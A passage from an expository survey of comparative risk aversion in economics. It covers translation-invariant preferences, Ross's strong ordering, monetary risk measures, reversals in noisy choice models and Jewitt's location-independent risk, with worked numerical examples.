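Quiggin and Chambers (1998) applied the function to choice under uncertainty in *Risk Premiums and Benefit Measures for Generalized-Expected-Utility Theories*. They used it to derive risk premiums for people who need not maximise expected utility, assuming monotonicity, transitivity, continuity and a preference for certainty over risk.

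In *Primal and dual approaches to the analysis of risk aversion*, a later draft, Chambers and Quiggin (2001) distinguish the price a person would pay for an asset from the price at which they would sell it. They prove that the two prices are always equal only under constant absolute risk aversion, their name for translation invariance. Ann would pay 12.8 to move from g to f, but if she already held f, she would accept 7.11 to go back to g. The compensation makes her richer, so she minds the extra risk less.

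However, their definition of "more risk averse" is close to Yaari's and amounts to having lower certainty equivalents. They had a price for any swap but didn't use it to compare two people's prices for partial reductions in risk.

### Two tests for translation-invariant preferences

As in the previous section, the weak test is U_B(g) ≤ U_A(g) for every g. It doesn't depend on translation invariance, because the mean of g is a sure amount, so the price of swapping g for it is always the mean minus the certainty equivalent.

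The strong definition, due to the economist Stephen Ross, compares Ann's and Bob's prices for every move from g to a less risky f. If both preferences are translation-invariant, Bob's price is at least Ann's when

U_B(f) − U_B(g) ≥ U_A(f) − U_A(g),

or, after rearranging,

U_A(g) − U_B(g) ≥ U_A(f) − U_B(f).

So Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann exactly when the gap U_A − U_B never falls as risk rises. The gap is zero for sure amounts, and every payoff is at least as risky as its mean. If the gap never falls as risk rises, it is therefore never negative, so the strong test implies the weak one.

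The rank-dependent scorer from the first section passes only the weak test against a risk-neutral person. The scorer's weights add up to one, so the preference is translation-invariant. But the gap falls from 4 to 2 when (20, 40, 60, 80) is replaced by the riskier (20, 30, 70, 80).

The test is easiest to pass when Ann and Bob subtract different multiples of the same penalty from the mean. Suppose Ann's certainty equivalent is the mean minus k_A times the variance, and Bob's is the mean minus k_B times the variance. The gap is then (k_B − k_A) times the variance. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) notes that an increase in risk never lowers the variance, so Bob is strongly more risk averse whenever k_B ≥ k_A.

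### Exponential utility

People with exponential utility also have translation-invariant preferences. Their certainty equivalent for f is −(1/a) · ln E[exp(−af)]. Adding a constant c to f multiplies the expectation by exp(−ac), which raises the certainty equivalent by c.

A person with a higher coefficient a is always weakly more risk averse, but the strong test can fail. In one example, Ann has a = 1, Bob has a = 2, and there are three equally likely states, with f = (0, 3, 3) and g = (0, 2, 4).

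| | Ann, a = 1 | Bob, a = 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent of f | 1.004 | 0.547 | 0.457 |
| Certainty equivalent of g | 0.956 | 0.540 | 0.416 |
| Switching price from g to f | 0.048 | 0.007 | |

Ann would pay about seven times as much as Bob to remove this risk, although Bob's certainty equivalent is lower for both payoffs. If the first state could not occur, the swap would remove the bet from the previous section, an even chance of winning or losing 1, and Bob would pay more than Ann. But they must also pay in the first state, which is the worst one. An extra unit of money is worth more at 0 than at 3, by a factor of about 20 for Ann and about 400 for Bob. Bob is therefore more averse to paying in the worst state, which makes him less willing to pay to reduce risk in the other two.

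### A mixture of the mean and the worst half

Now suppose that Ann and Bob each value a payoff at

U(f) = (1 − λ) × mean + λ × average of the worst half of outcomes,

with λ between 0 and 1. If λ = 0, the person is risk neutral. If λ = 1, only the worst half matters. Adding a sure amount raises both averages by that amount, so the preference is translation-invariant for any λ.

The gap between Ann and Bob is

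U_A − U_B = (λ_B − λ_A) × (mean − average of the worst half).

When risk rises, the mean stays the same, and the running-total test from the first section shows that the average of the worst half cannot rise. So if λ_B ≥ λ_A, the gap never falls, and Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann. The same argument works for the worst tenth or any other share. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018) cites the result that, if two payoffs have the same mean, one is less risky exactly when the average of its worst outcomes is at least as high as the other's for every share.

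In this example, Ann has λ = 0.2, Bob has λ = 0.6, and the payoffs in the four states are f = (20, 40, 60, 80) and g = (20, 30, 70, 80).

| | Mean | Worst half | Ann, λ = 0.2 | Bob, λ = 0.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 50 | 30 | 46 | 38 | 8 |
| g | 50 | 25 | 45 | 35 | 10 |

Ann would pay 1 to move from g to f, and Bob would pay 3. For payoffs with equal means, the price is λ times the difference between their worst-half averages, so Bob pays three times as much as Ann. Both pay nothing for a reduction in risk that stays within one half of the outcomes, such as a move from (10, 50, 60, 80) to f. The strong definition permits this because it only requires Bob to pay at least as much as Ann.

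The mean minus the worst-half average equals the average distance of the outcomes from their median. *Optimal insurance with mean-deviation measures* (2023) gives general formulas for these two measures, which coincide in this case. The certainty equivalent in this family is therefore the mean minus λ times the average distance from the median, which is the simplest case of Principi's model of complexity. A λ above 1 would violate dominance, as it did in that model, but the strong test would still work.

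Exponential and worst-half preferences respond differently to larger risks. With a = 1, doubling the stakes of a bet that wins or loses 1 raises the exponential premium from 0.43 to 1.33 and the worst-half premium from λ to 2λ. Adding a second, independent bet of the same size instead doubles the exponential premium to 0.87 but leaves the worst-half premium at λ, because the worst half of the combined results still averages −1. Tsanakas and Desli (2003) regard the exponential rule and rules that reweight outcomes as complementary, find neither completely satisfactory as a measure of risk, and propose combining them.

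Translation invariance therefore does not cover risky additions to wealth. Requiring that independent background risks also leave choices unchanged is much more restrictive. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) shows that, among law-invariant preferences that respect dominance, only those represented by weighted averages of exponential certainty equivalents meet this requirement.

### Monetary risk measures

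In finance, translation invariance is usually part of the definition of a risk measure. A monetary risk measure assigns a number to each payoff. If one payoff pays at least as much as another in every state, its number is no higher, and adding a sure amount c to a payoff lowers its number by c. Hamel calls the second property cash-additivity and notes that other authors call it translation invariance, translation equivariance or simply additivity.

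If Ann's preference is translation-invariant and respects dominance, −U(f) is a monetary risk measure. It can be read as a capital requirement, the smallest sum that must be added to f to make it acceptable, meaning that Ann ranks it at least as high as 0. Hamel shows that a measure and its set of acceptable positions determine each other. For Yaari's comparison, we therefore need to check only whether Bob's acceptance set lies inside Ann's for the sure amount 0, rather than for every sure amount.

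A monetary risk measure need not express risk aversion. Value-at-Risk, which banks have used widely, depends only on the outcome that separates a chosen share of the worst cases from the rest. Suppose a position loses 1,000 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise gains 10. At the 5 percent level, its Value-at-Risk is the same as that of a sure gain of 10, although its mean is −0.1.

Convex measures do better. Under a convex measure, the risk of a mixture of two positions is never greater than the same mixture of their separate risks. He and colleagues point out that every law-invariant convex monetary measure gives a strongly risk-averse preference. The exponential and worst-half measures are both in this class. But the exponential example showed that Ann and Bob can both be strongly risk averse without either being strongly more risk averse than the other.

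### Whether risk aversion should depend on wealth

Translation invariance requires that people treat a given risk the same way however rich they are, and this is the main objection to it. Under expected utility, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient must then be constant, so utility must be linear or exponential. That excludes logarithmic utility, under which people pay less to avoid a given bet as they grow richer.

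The consequences for investment are also implausible. An investor with sure wealth w who puts a sum s into shares with excess return x has the certainty equivalent w + U(sx). The best s doesn't depend on w, so a millionaire and a billionaire with the same preference would put the same sum into shares. Worst-half preferences are even odder, because U(sx) = s · U(x) means that an investor who gains anything from holding shares wants as many as possible.

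*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) rejects the assumption of translation invariance for choices in which people don't know the probabilities. In its model, the weights a person gives to events can depend on how well off they are overall, so an extra sure sum can change how they value the remaining uncertainty. The assumption holds in that model only if the weights are fixed.

A separate objection is that a bank sets aside capital today to cover losses that occur later, and the exchange rate between money at the two dates depends on interest rates. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, therefore propose a weaker condition, under which an extra sure unit later reduces the capital needed today by at most one unit. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) describes the same relaxation for non-constant interest rates. Hamel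 adds that cash-additivity presupposes a reference asset that cannot default, which financial crises have made doubtful. This objection is weaker for the switching price, because Ann pays r in the same money and at the same time as she receives f.

Neither objection counts against the definitions of "more risk averse", because the switching price does not require translation invariance. Maccheroni and colleagues say that preferences generally lack this property. They prove that someone who is weakly or strongly risk averse at one level of initial wealth is so at every level, though the degree can change. Similarly, the strong definition compares Ann and Bob on every pair f and g, including the pairs we get by adding 100 to both. Bob therefore has to pay at least as much as Ann at every level of wealth, though the amount each pays can vary with wealth.

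Even capital requirements do not need a translation-invariant preference. If a regulator with square-root utility accepts any position at least as good as a fixed g, the capital required for f is −ρ(g,f). This amount falls by c when f rises by c, by the identity that holds for all switching prices. Hamel's "shortfall" measures work the same way, with a fixed threshold for expected loss instead of g.

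Without translation invariance, though, we can no longer read prices off certainty equivalents. In the earlier example, g = (0, 80) and f = (16, 64), Ann has square-root utility, and Bob uses the worst-half rule with λ = 0.9. Ann would pay 12.8 to swap g for the safer payoff f, and Bob would pay 14.4, even though the difference between the two certainty equivalents is larger for Ann (16) than for Bob (14.4).

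## The strong definition: comparing every reduction of risk

If Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann, he will pay at least as much as she will to get rid of a risk altogether. But he may pay less than she will to get rid of part of it. Take four equally likely states and the payoffs

f = (0, 0, −2, −2) and g = (1, −1, −2, −2).

Both payoffs are −2 in the last two states. They differ only in the first two, where g adds a bet of 1, so f is less risky. If Ann and Bob have exponential utility with coefficients of 1 and 2 respectively, Ann would pay 0.063 to move from g to f, and Bob would pay only 0.024.

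As in the exponential example of the previous section, the reason is that Ann and Bob must pay in the bad states too, and Bob minds that more. When each makes a small sure payment, the bad states account for 88 percent of Ann's loss of expected utility and 98 percent of Bob's.

The same swap has the following prices for people with other coefficients.

| Coefficient | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
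| Price of moving from g to f | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.024 | 0.0007 |

The price peaks at about 0.07, for a coefficient of roughly two-thirds, and then falls towards zero. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, explain this pattern by considering someone who is extremely risk averse. This person judges a payoff almost entirely by its worst outcome, which is −2 under both f and g, and so hardly cares which one they get. Moderately risk-averse people care most because they still give weight to outcomes in the good states.

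### Ross's definition

In *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, Ross (1981) argued that the Arrow–Pratt measures are generally too weak for comparing one risky situation with another, and proposed a stronger ordering. Richard Kihlstrom, David Romer and Steven Williams noticed the same problem that year in a study of people whose initial wealth is random.

In terms of the switching price, Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann if

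ρ_B(g,f) ≥ ρ_A(g,f) whenever f is less risky than g.

Ross worked with expected utility. Maccheroni and colleagues state the definition in this form for any law-invariant, transitive, monotone and priced preferences, and most of its direct consequences require no further assumptions. The weak definition covers only the case where f is the mean of g. Since the mean of g is less risky than g, the strong definition implies the weak one.

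We could also compare the compensation that Ann and Bob would demand for taking on more risk. If Ann holds f, her compensation for switching to the riskier g is the sum m that makes g + m exactly as good to her as f. Denuit and Eeckhoudt (2012), in *Risk Attitudes and the Value of Risk Transformations*, note that Ross and the economists who extended his work considered only payments for reducing risk. They prove that, under expected utility, Bob will always pay at least as much as Ann to reduce risk if and only if he always demands at least as much as she does to take on more.

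The result does not depend on expected utility. If g + m is as good as f for Ann, then m is the most she would pay to move from g + m to f + m, because paying m out of f + m leaves f. The payoff f + m is less risky than g + m, so a strongly more risk-averse Bob would pay at least m for the same move. He therefore ranks f at least as high as g + m, so he needs at least m in compensation to accept g instead of f. The converse follows in the same way. A person's buying and selling prices can differ, but this does not affect the result, because the definition covers f and g with any sure amount added to both.

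### The theorem for expected utility

Suppose Ann and Bob both maximise expected utility, and that their utility functions have positive slopes and negative second derivatives. Ross's theorem says that Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann if and only if some number λ satisfies

u_B''(x)/u_A''(x) ≥ λ ≥ u_B'(y)/u_A'(y) for all x and y.

Equivalently, Bob's utility has the form u_B = λu_A + G, where λ is positive and G is a concave function that never increases. To check this, let G = u_B − λu_A. Its slope, u_B' − λu_A', is never positive if λ is at least u_B'/u_A' everywhere. Its second derivative, u_B'' − λu_A'', is never positive if u_B''/u_A'' is at least λ everywhere, because u_A'' is negative.

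Liu and Neilson (2017), in *Alternative Approaches to Comparative nth-Degree Risk Aversion*, write the condition in a way that shows how it differs from Pratt's:

−u_B''(x)/u_B'(y) ≥ −u_A''(x)/u_A'(y) for all x and y.

Pratt's condition is the special case x = y. We can think of x as the level of wealth at which a spread occurs and y as a level at which the person has to pay to avoid it. If initial wealth is certain and the risk is small, the two levels are nearly equal. But in the opening example, the spread occurs around 0, while most of the utility lost by paying is lost at −2.

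To prove that the condition is sufficient, let f be less risky than g, and let r be Ann's price for moving from g to f. She is risk averse, so r is at least zero. Bob's expected utility from f − r is

E[u_B(f − r)] = λE[u_A(f − r)] + E[G(f − r)].

By the definition of r, E[u_A(f − r)] equals E[u_A(g)]. Since G is decreasing and r is not negative, E[G(f − r)] is at least E[G(f)]. Since G is concave and f is less risky than g, E[G(f)] is at least E[G(g)]. Putting these together,

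E[u_B(f − r)] ≥ λE[u_A(g)] + E[G(g)] = E[u_B(g)].

Bob therefore ranks f − r at least as high as g, so his price is at least r.

In this proof, Bob dislikes the extra risk at least as much as λ times Ann's utility would imply, because G is concave, and he minds paying no more than it would imply, because G is decreasing. Bob's utility is also more concave than Ann's in Pratt's theorem, but there is no such limit there on how much he minds paying when he is already badly off.

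For the converse, let f pay x with probability p and y otherwise. Let g be the same, except that it replaces x with an even chance of x + h or x − h. When h is small, the price of moving from g to f is approximately

½h² · p · (−u''(x)) / [p · u'(x) + (1 − p) · u'(y)].

The numerator is the expected utility lost through the spread, and the bracket is the expected utility lost per unit paid. As p shrinks, the bracket approaches u'(y). The ratio of Bob's price to Ann's then approaches u_B''(x)/u_A''(x) divided by u_B'(y)/u_A'(y). If Ross's condition fails for some x and y, this ratio is below 1, so Ann would pay more than Bob for some reduction in risk. Denuit and Eeckhoudt use payoffs built in this way and extend the argument to other changes in risk, such as those that keep the mean and variance fixed but move risk from high levels of wealth to low ones.

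Machina and Neilson (1987), in *The Ross Characterization of Risk Aversion*, strengthened the theorem. As Liu and Neilson describe the result, the payment can vary across states, as it would if someone paid in company shares instead of cash. Let η be any random amount that is never negative, and ask how many units of η a person would give up to have f instead of g. Bob gives up at least as many units as Ann, for every f, g and η, under exactly the same condition on their utility functions. The proof of sufficiency hardly changes, because subtracting a non-negative amount from f still cannot lower G. Machina and Neilson also extended the result to smooth preferences outside expected utility.

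### How far exponential and power utilities pass the test

Ross's condition shows exactly when two people with exponential utility are comparable. For Ann with a coefficient of 1 and Bob with a coefficient of 2,

u_B''(x)/u_A''(x) = 4 · exp(−x) and u_B'(y)/u_A'(y) = 2 · exp(−y).

Suppose all amounts lie between a lowest sum m and a highest sum M. The first ratio is smallest at M and the second is largest at m, so a suitable λ exists only if 4 · exp(−M) ≥ 2 · exp(−m). This simplifies to

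M − m ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The range has to include the amounts people hold after paying. In the opening example, the payoffs run from −2 to 1, a span of 3. If we divide every amount in f and g by 5, the span falls to 0.6, and the prices are 0.0080 for Ann and 0.0124 for Bob. Bob, who is more risk-averse, now pays more, as the theorem requires.

For coefficients a and b, with b the larger, the same calculation gives a maximum span of ln(b/a)/(b − a). If Ann's coefficient is 0.001 per dollar and Bob's is 0.002, Bob isn't strongly more risk averse than Ann once their possible wealth varies by more than $693. Neither is especially risk averse, since Ann would pay only about $5 and Bob about $10 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100.

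With power and logarithmic utility, the limit is on the ratio of the highest sum to the lowest. If Ann has utility √x and Bob has utility ln x, the highest sum can be at most four times the lowest. If the ratio is larger, the order of the prices can reverse. Let f = (1, 1, 100, 100) and g = (1, 1, 50, 150). Ann would pay 0.53 to move from g to f, and Bob would pay 0.13, because giving up part of one's last unit of money greatly lowers logarithmic utility.

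### When Ann is risk neutral

A risk-neutral Ann is indifferent between payoffs with the same mean, so her price for any reduction in risk is zero. Bob is strongly more risk averse than she is exactly when his price for every reduction in risk is at least zero. This holds exactly when he always ranks the less risky payoff at least as high, which is the definition of strong risk aversion. Maccheroni and colleagues prove this equivalence for all monotone priced preferences and believe it is new. Similarly, under the weak definition, Bob is more risk averse than a risk-neutral Ann exactly when he is weakly risk averse.

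Under expected utility, every Bob with a concave utility function passes this test, however widely the payoffs range. With r = 0, the proof doesn't need G to be decreasing, which is the restrictive part of Ross's condition. Exponential utility causes trouble only when we compare two people who would both pay for the reduction in risk.

### Too many unranked pairs?

Once we allow arbitrarily large sums of money, Ross's condition becomes extremely hard to satisfy. Suppose Ann's marginal utility u_A' falls towards zero as she gets richer, as it does with exponential, logarithmic and square-root utility. If Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann, his marginal utility is

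u_B' = λu_A' + G'.

The slope G' is never positive, and because G is concave, it never rises. If G' were negative at some level of wealth, it would be at least as negative at all higher levels. But λu_A' approaches zero as wealth grows, so Bob's marginal utility would eventually turn negative, which contradicts the assumption that he likes money. G must therefore be constant, which means Bob has the same preferences as Ann. No expected-utility maximiser with different preferences is strongly more risk averse than she is.

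Pratt himself rejected the view that greater risk aversion should have such strong implications. Pratt (1990), in *The Logic of Partial-Risk Aversion*, considers someone who would pay more than another person to insure any risk on its own, but less to insure the same risk when a second risk is present. Ross had proposed excluding such cases, but Pratt argues that some are natural and that excluding them has "peculiar and undesirable properties". In his view, Ross's conditions restrict how choices respond to changed circumstances and do not follow from the idea of greater risk aversion.

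The opening example supports Pratt on this point. Bob has an understandable reason to keep his money, since he may be about to lose 2, and it would be odd to treat his caution about that loss as evidence that he is *less* risk averse than Ann. Keffert and Schweizer likewise conclude that this pair of payoffs is a poor test of how risk averse somebody is.

But an economist who wants to predict which of two people will pay more for a partial reduction in risk still needs Ross's condition. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so any weaker condition on the two utility functions will give the wrong prediction for some reductions in risk. Denuit and Eeckhoudt call the stronger measure indispensable for this purpose. This is compatible with Pratt's view that the phrase "more risk averse" fits the weak definition better.

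One way to rank more pairs is to limit the sums of money under consideration. Liu and Meyer (2013), in *Normalized measures of concavity and Ross's strongly more risk averse order*, characterise Ross's ordering on a bounded interval, which an economist can choose to suit the decision at hand. We can get a test of this kind by dividing −u''(x) by the slope of u at the lowest sum in the interval, m. Bob is then strongly more risk averse than Ann on the interval exactly when

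−u_B''(x)/u_B'(m) ≥ −u_A''(x)/u_A'(m) for every x in it.

We can show this by rescaling both utility functions to have a slope of 1 at m. Bob's slope then falls at least as fast as Ann's from the same starting point, so it is never above hers, and λ = 1 satisfies Ross's condition. This version is easier to use than the original because it compares two functions of a single variable. However, the interval must cover every level of total wealth Ann and Bob might end up with, not only the stakes of the choice. The $693 limit would not be a problem in a laboratory experiment if the subjects' other wealth were certain, but it would rule out most decisions about houses or pensions.

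Another reply is to use different utility functions. Suppose Ann and Bob both have utility x − α · exp(−x), with α = 1 for Ann and α = 2 for Bob. Economists call this form linex because it combines a linear term with an exponential one. Bob's second derivative is always twice Ann's, and his slope is always between one and two times hers, so λ = 2 works for all sums of money. In the opening example, Ann would now pay 0.051 and Bob 0.056. Liu and Meyer mention a wider class of such families, in which other concave functions replace the exponential term and a larger weight on that function still makes a person strongly more risk averse.

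In *When Ross meets Bell*, Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2013) show that linex utility also follows from assumptions about how Ross's measure behaves. Linex utility belongs to a class that David Bell had introduced for unrelated reasons, in which a person's preference between two gambles switches at most once as wealth rises. Its drawback is that marginal utility levels off at a positive number, so very rich people with linex utility are almost risk neutral.

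The difficulty comes as much from expected utility as from Ross's definition. Two people who subtract different multiples of the variance from the mean, or who put different weights on the worst half of outcomes, are comparable for all payoffs, as we saw in the previous section. For people who maximise expected utility with the usual utility functions, it is more practical to still compare prices, but for fewer kinds of spread, which leads to definitions between the weak and the strong one.

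### Reversals in noisy choice

So far Ann and Bob have always chosen the payoff they prefer. Real people's choices are less consistent, so economists who estimate risk aversion from data usually add noise to the model. In a common version, Ann chooses f over g with probability

F(E[u_A(f)] − E[u_A(g)]),

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = ½. The larger the difference in expected utility, the more often she picks the better payoff. The widely used logit and probit models have this form.

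Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, call it a reversal when the more risk-averse of two people chooses the less risky of two payoffs less often than the other person does. In their main example, Ann and Bob have power utility, with marginal utility x^(−γ) at x. We exchange their names here so that Bob is again the more risk averse, with γ = 0.8 to Ann's 0.3. Both have normally distributed noise, with a variance of 0.5 for Bob and 1 for Ann. They choose between a sure amount and a coin toss with the same mean, first at the original stakes and then with every amount tripled. The table shows how often each picks the sure amount.

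| Original choice | Bob | Ann | Bob, tripled | Ann, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, or a toss for 4 or 12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| 10, or a toss for 4 or 16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| 14, or a toss for 6 or 22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

At the original stakes, Bob chooses the sure amount more often, as expected. When the stakes triple, Ann chooses it more often, although Bob is still more risk averse and has less noise. For the first choice, the order changes once the stakes are about 1.96 times their original size. An economist who fitted this model to only the tripled choices would conclude that Ann was less risk averse than Bob, even though she had chosen the sure amount more often.

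The reversal occurs because, with power utility, multiplying all amounts by k multiplies a difference in expected utility by k^(1−γ), which is k^0.2 for Bob and k^0.7 for Ann. Ann's difference grows faster, so as k increases, the noise affects her choices less and less compared with Bob's. With exponential utility, adding a sure amount to both payoffs has a similar effect. If Ann and Bob in the opening example have utility −exp(−ax)/a, with a = 1 for Ann and a = 2 for Bob, and the same logit noise, Bob chooses f 67 percent of the time and Ann 57 percent. Adding 1 to every amount in f and g changes these figures to 52.3 percent for Bob and 52.5 percent for Ann, although it doesn't change either person's preference between f and g.

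This example also shows that prices and choice frequencies can rank Ann and Bob differently. Before we add anything, Bob chooses f more often than Ann but would pay less for it. His choice frequency depends on the difference in expected utility between f and g, while his price depends on that difference relative to the utility he loses by paying.

Wilcox pointed out in 2011 that reversals occur with exponential and power utility. Wilcox proposed dividing the difference in expected utility by the range of utilities on offer, a model called contextual utility. This avoids reversals when all the payoffs use the same three outcomes, but in 2018 Apesteguia and Ballester showed that it can fail with more than three. They proposed instead that each person draws a coefficient of risk aversion at random before each choice and then chooses without error. But under this model, a person who only draws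 risk-averse coefficients always picks the less risky of two payoffs with the same mean. Unless one adds a separate chance of error, the model rules out reversals for such pairs only by predicting that nobody makes a mistake.

Sung and Wincelberg show that estimating each person's noise along with their risk aversion does not solve the problem, although other economists had suggested that it largely would. For any two people with different exponential utilities, or different power utilities, some pair of payoffs produces a reversal, whatever noise function F each person has. This remains true if the amount of noise also depends on the payoffs, as long as it changes continuously with them. Applying the noise to certainty equivalents instead of expected utilities does not prevent reversals either.

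The main theorem covers utility functions in general. If Bob is weakly more risk averse than Ann, reversals occur under every specification of this kind exactly when the curvature ratio u_A''(x)/u_B''(x) has no upper bound. For exponential utilities with coefficients 1 and 2, the ratio is exp(x)/4, which grows without limit as x rises.

If the ratio never exceeds some number k, then k · u_B − u_A is concave. Therefore, for any f less risky than g, k times Bob's difference in expected utility between f and g is at least Ann's. If Ann and Bob have the same F, but Bob's noise is 1/k times as large as Ann's, he chooses f at least as often as she does.

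If the ratio has no upper bound, we can find a less risky f and a riskier g for which Ann's difference in expected utility is as many times Bob's as we like. We then replace g with a gamble that gives g with a small probability and f otherwise. Both differences shrink in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. When the differences are close to zero, the probability of choosing f exceeds one half by roughly a fixed multiple of the difference. The multiples for Ann and Bob depend on their noise, but whatever the multiples are, a large enough ratio makes Ann choose f over the new gamble more often than Bob does.

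Ross's condition implies that the curvature ratio is bounded, because u_B''/u_A'' ≥ λ is the same as u_A''/u_B'' ≤ 1/λ. So if Bob is strongly more risk averse than Ann, some specification of the noise avoids reversals. The converse fails because the theorem on noisy choice has no counterpart to Ross's condition on slopes, which limits how much paying can hurt Bob. For example, two exponential utilities have a bounded curvature ratio on any bounded range of money, but with coefficients 1 and 2 they violate Ross's condition once the range exceeds 0.69. The impossibility result therefore depends on unlimited stakes. But as the table shows, a model with noise levels estimated at one set of stakes can go wrong when the stakes only triple.

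Sung and Wincelberg recommend replacing the usual utility functions with families that keep the curvature ratio bounded. One option is a weighted average of two exponential functions, or of two power functions, with the same coefficients for everybody. People then differ only in the weight they put on the more risk-averse function. If the less risk-averse function in an exponential mixture is a straight line, the mixture is linex utility, which also satisfies Ross's condition. If both functions have positive coefficients, marginal utility falls to zero, so Ross's condition does not hold across the whole range of sums of money, although reversals can still be avoided.

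Another option is the equicautious HARA family, in which the reciprocal of the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is linear in wealth with the same slope for everyone. For example, two people with logarithmic utility who differ only in their wealth apart from the payoff belong to this family. Both kinds of family also avoid the corresponding problem when people choose among more than two payoffs.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as these families allow. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by David Bruner, in which more risk-averse subjects less often chose the riskier of two payoffs with the same mean. This is evidence against models in which reversals occur systematically as stakes rise, but it does not rule out reversals, especially for pairs like the one at the start of this section.

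Keffert and Schweizer think it is too strict to forbid reversals for every increase in risk. They would forbid them only for pairs of payoffs where the price of switching from one to the other rises with risk aversion. This rule still applies to every choice between a sure amount and a gamble, including those in the table, so adding noise to expected utility fails their test too. Exponential utility passes if the noise is added to certainty equivalents. With exponential utility, the switching price is the difference between the two certainty equivalents, so if Ann and Bob have the same noise, Ann chooses f more often than Bob only when she would also pay more to switch to it.

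## Comparing on restricted kinds of spread

When Pratt's ranking and the price of a partial reduction in risk disagreed, Ross imposed a stronger condition on Bob's utility function. The alternative is to weaken the comparison, so that Bob has to pay at least as much as Ann for some partial reductions in risk but not all. The reduction that produced the disagreement, from (1, −1, −2, −2) to (0, 0, −2, −2), only removes a bet from the two good states. A definition that ignores reductions of this kind might still cover most of the ones that matter.

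### Monotone spreads and dispersion

In 1992 John Quiggin proposed a narrower notion of added risk. Two payoffs are comonotone if, between any two states, one never rises while the other falls. A payoff g is a monotone spread of f if it has the same distribution as f + z, where z averages zero and is comonotone with f. Adding z therefore moves money from the worse states to the better ones. As Cohen puts it, there is no hedging between f and z.

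The table shows four spreads of f = (20, 40, 60, 80). All four are riskier than f by the running-total test, but only the first is a monotone spread. The last two columns refer to Ian Jewitt's order and its mirror image, both defined below.

| Spread of f | Change from f | Monotone | Left-monotone (Jewitt) | Right-monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 35, 65, 90) | −10, −5, +5, +10 | yes | yes | yes |
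| (10, 40, 70, 80) | −10, 0, +10, 0 | no | yes | no |
| (20, 30, 60, 90) | 0, −10, 0, +10 | no | no | yes |
| (20, 30, 70, 80) | 0, −10, +10, 0 | no | no | no |

The last row is the elementary spread from the first section. It takes 10 from the second state but nothing from the first, which is the worse state.

The statisticians Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann had already defined an order called dispersion for other purposes. For payoffs with equal means, it is equivalent to monotone spread. One distribution is more dispersed than another if the distance between any two of its quantiles is at least as large as the distance between the same two quantiles of the other. With equally likely states, we can check this by sorting the amounts and comparing the gaps between neighbouring ones. The gaps are 20, 20 and 20 in f and 25, 30 and 25 in the first row, so the first row is more dispersed than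 f. The last row is not, because its gaps are 10, 40 and 10, which puts the two worst amounts closer together than in f.

Dispersion suits a comparison of prices because adding a sure amount to a payoff leaves all its gaps unchanged. Suppose that g is a monotone spread of f, that Ann and Bob maximise expected utility, and that Ann's price for moving from g to f is r. With the states sorted from worst to best, g minus (f − r) never falls. So g pays less than f − r up to some point and more after it, and the same is true of Ann's utilities from the two payoffs. These have the same average by the definition of r, so her utility from g is riskier than her utility from f − r. If Bob's utility is a concave transform of Ann's, he ranks f − r at least as high as g, so his price is at least r.

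The argument fails for the troublesome swap because the payoffs cross more than once. After a small payment, the safer payoff is lower than the riskier one in the two bad states, higher in the next state and lower again in the best. If we instead compare (0, 0, −2, −2) with a monotone spread of it, (1, 0, −2, −3), the more risk-averse person would pay more to remove the spread. With exponential coefficients of 1 for Ann and 2 for Bob, Ann would pay 0.54 and Bob 0.71.

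Grant and Quiggin (2001), in *A Model-Free Definition of Increasing Uncertainty*, turn this into a definition of comparative aversion that does not need probabilities. Their basic change is a bet that adds one fixed amount in the better states and subtracts another in the worse ones. Bob is at least as averse as Ann if, whenever she ranks a payoff without such a bet at least as high as the payoff with it, he does too. They show that Bob's certainty equivalents are then no higher than Ann's. Under expected utility, the definition holds exactly when Ann and Bob agree on the probabilities and Bob's utility is a concave transform of Ann's. It therefore ranks the same people as Pratt's theorem, but adds a class of partial reductions in risk for which that ranking predicts who pays more.

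### Location-independent risk

The proof above works for any r, including negative ones. If Ann and Bob are both risk averse, their prices for reducing risk are never negative, so the requirement that g cross f − r once can be limited to r ≥ 0. More spreads meet this weaker requirement. Jewitt proposed the corresponding order in *Choosing Between Risky Prospects* (1989) and called it location-independent risk.

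For equally likely states, we sort the amounts and, for each one, add up how far the worse amounts fall short of it. A payoff is riskier than f in Jewitt's sense if none of its totals is smaller than the corresponding total for f. The totals for f are 20, 60 and 120. For (10, 40, 70, 80) they are 30, 90 and 120, so it is riskier than f. For (20, 30, 60, 90) the first total is only 10, so it is not. The mirror-image order adds up how far the better amounts exceed each one, and under it (20, 30, 60, 90) is riskier than f but (10, 40, 70, 80) is not. *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk, risk attitudes and applications* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2004) calls the two orders left-monotone and right-monotone, respectively, when the means are equal.

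Landsberger and Meilijson showed in *The Generating Process and an Extension of Jewitt's Location Independent Risk Concept* (1994) that, for spreads in Jewitt's order, premiums rank people with concave utilities the same way as the Arrow–Pratt measure does. For spreads in the dispersion order, this holds for all nondecreasing utilities. Neither class of spreads can be enlarged without losing this agreement. For any spread outside Jewitt's order, there are two risk-averse people whom the premium and the Arrow–Pratt measure rank differently.

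### Rank-dependent utility and the dual theory

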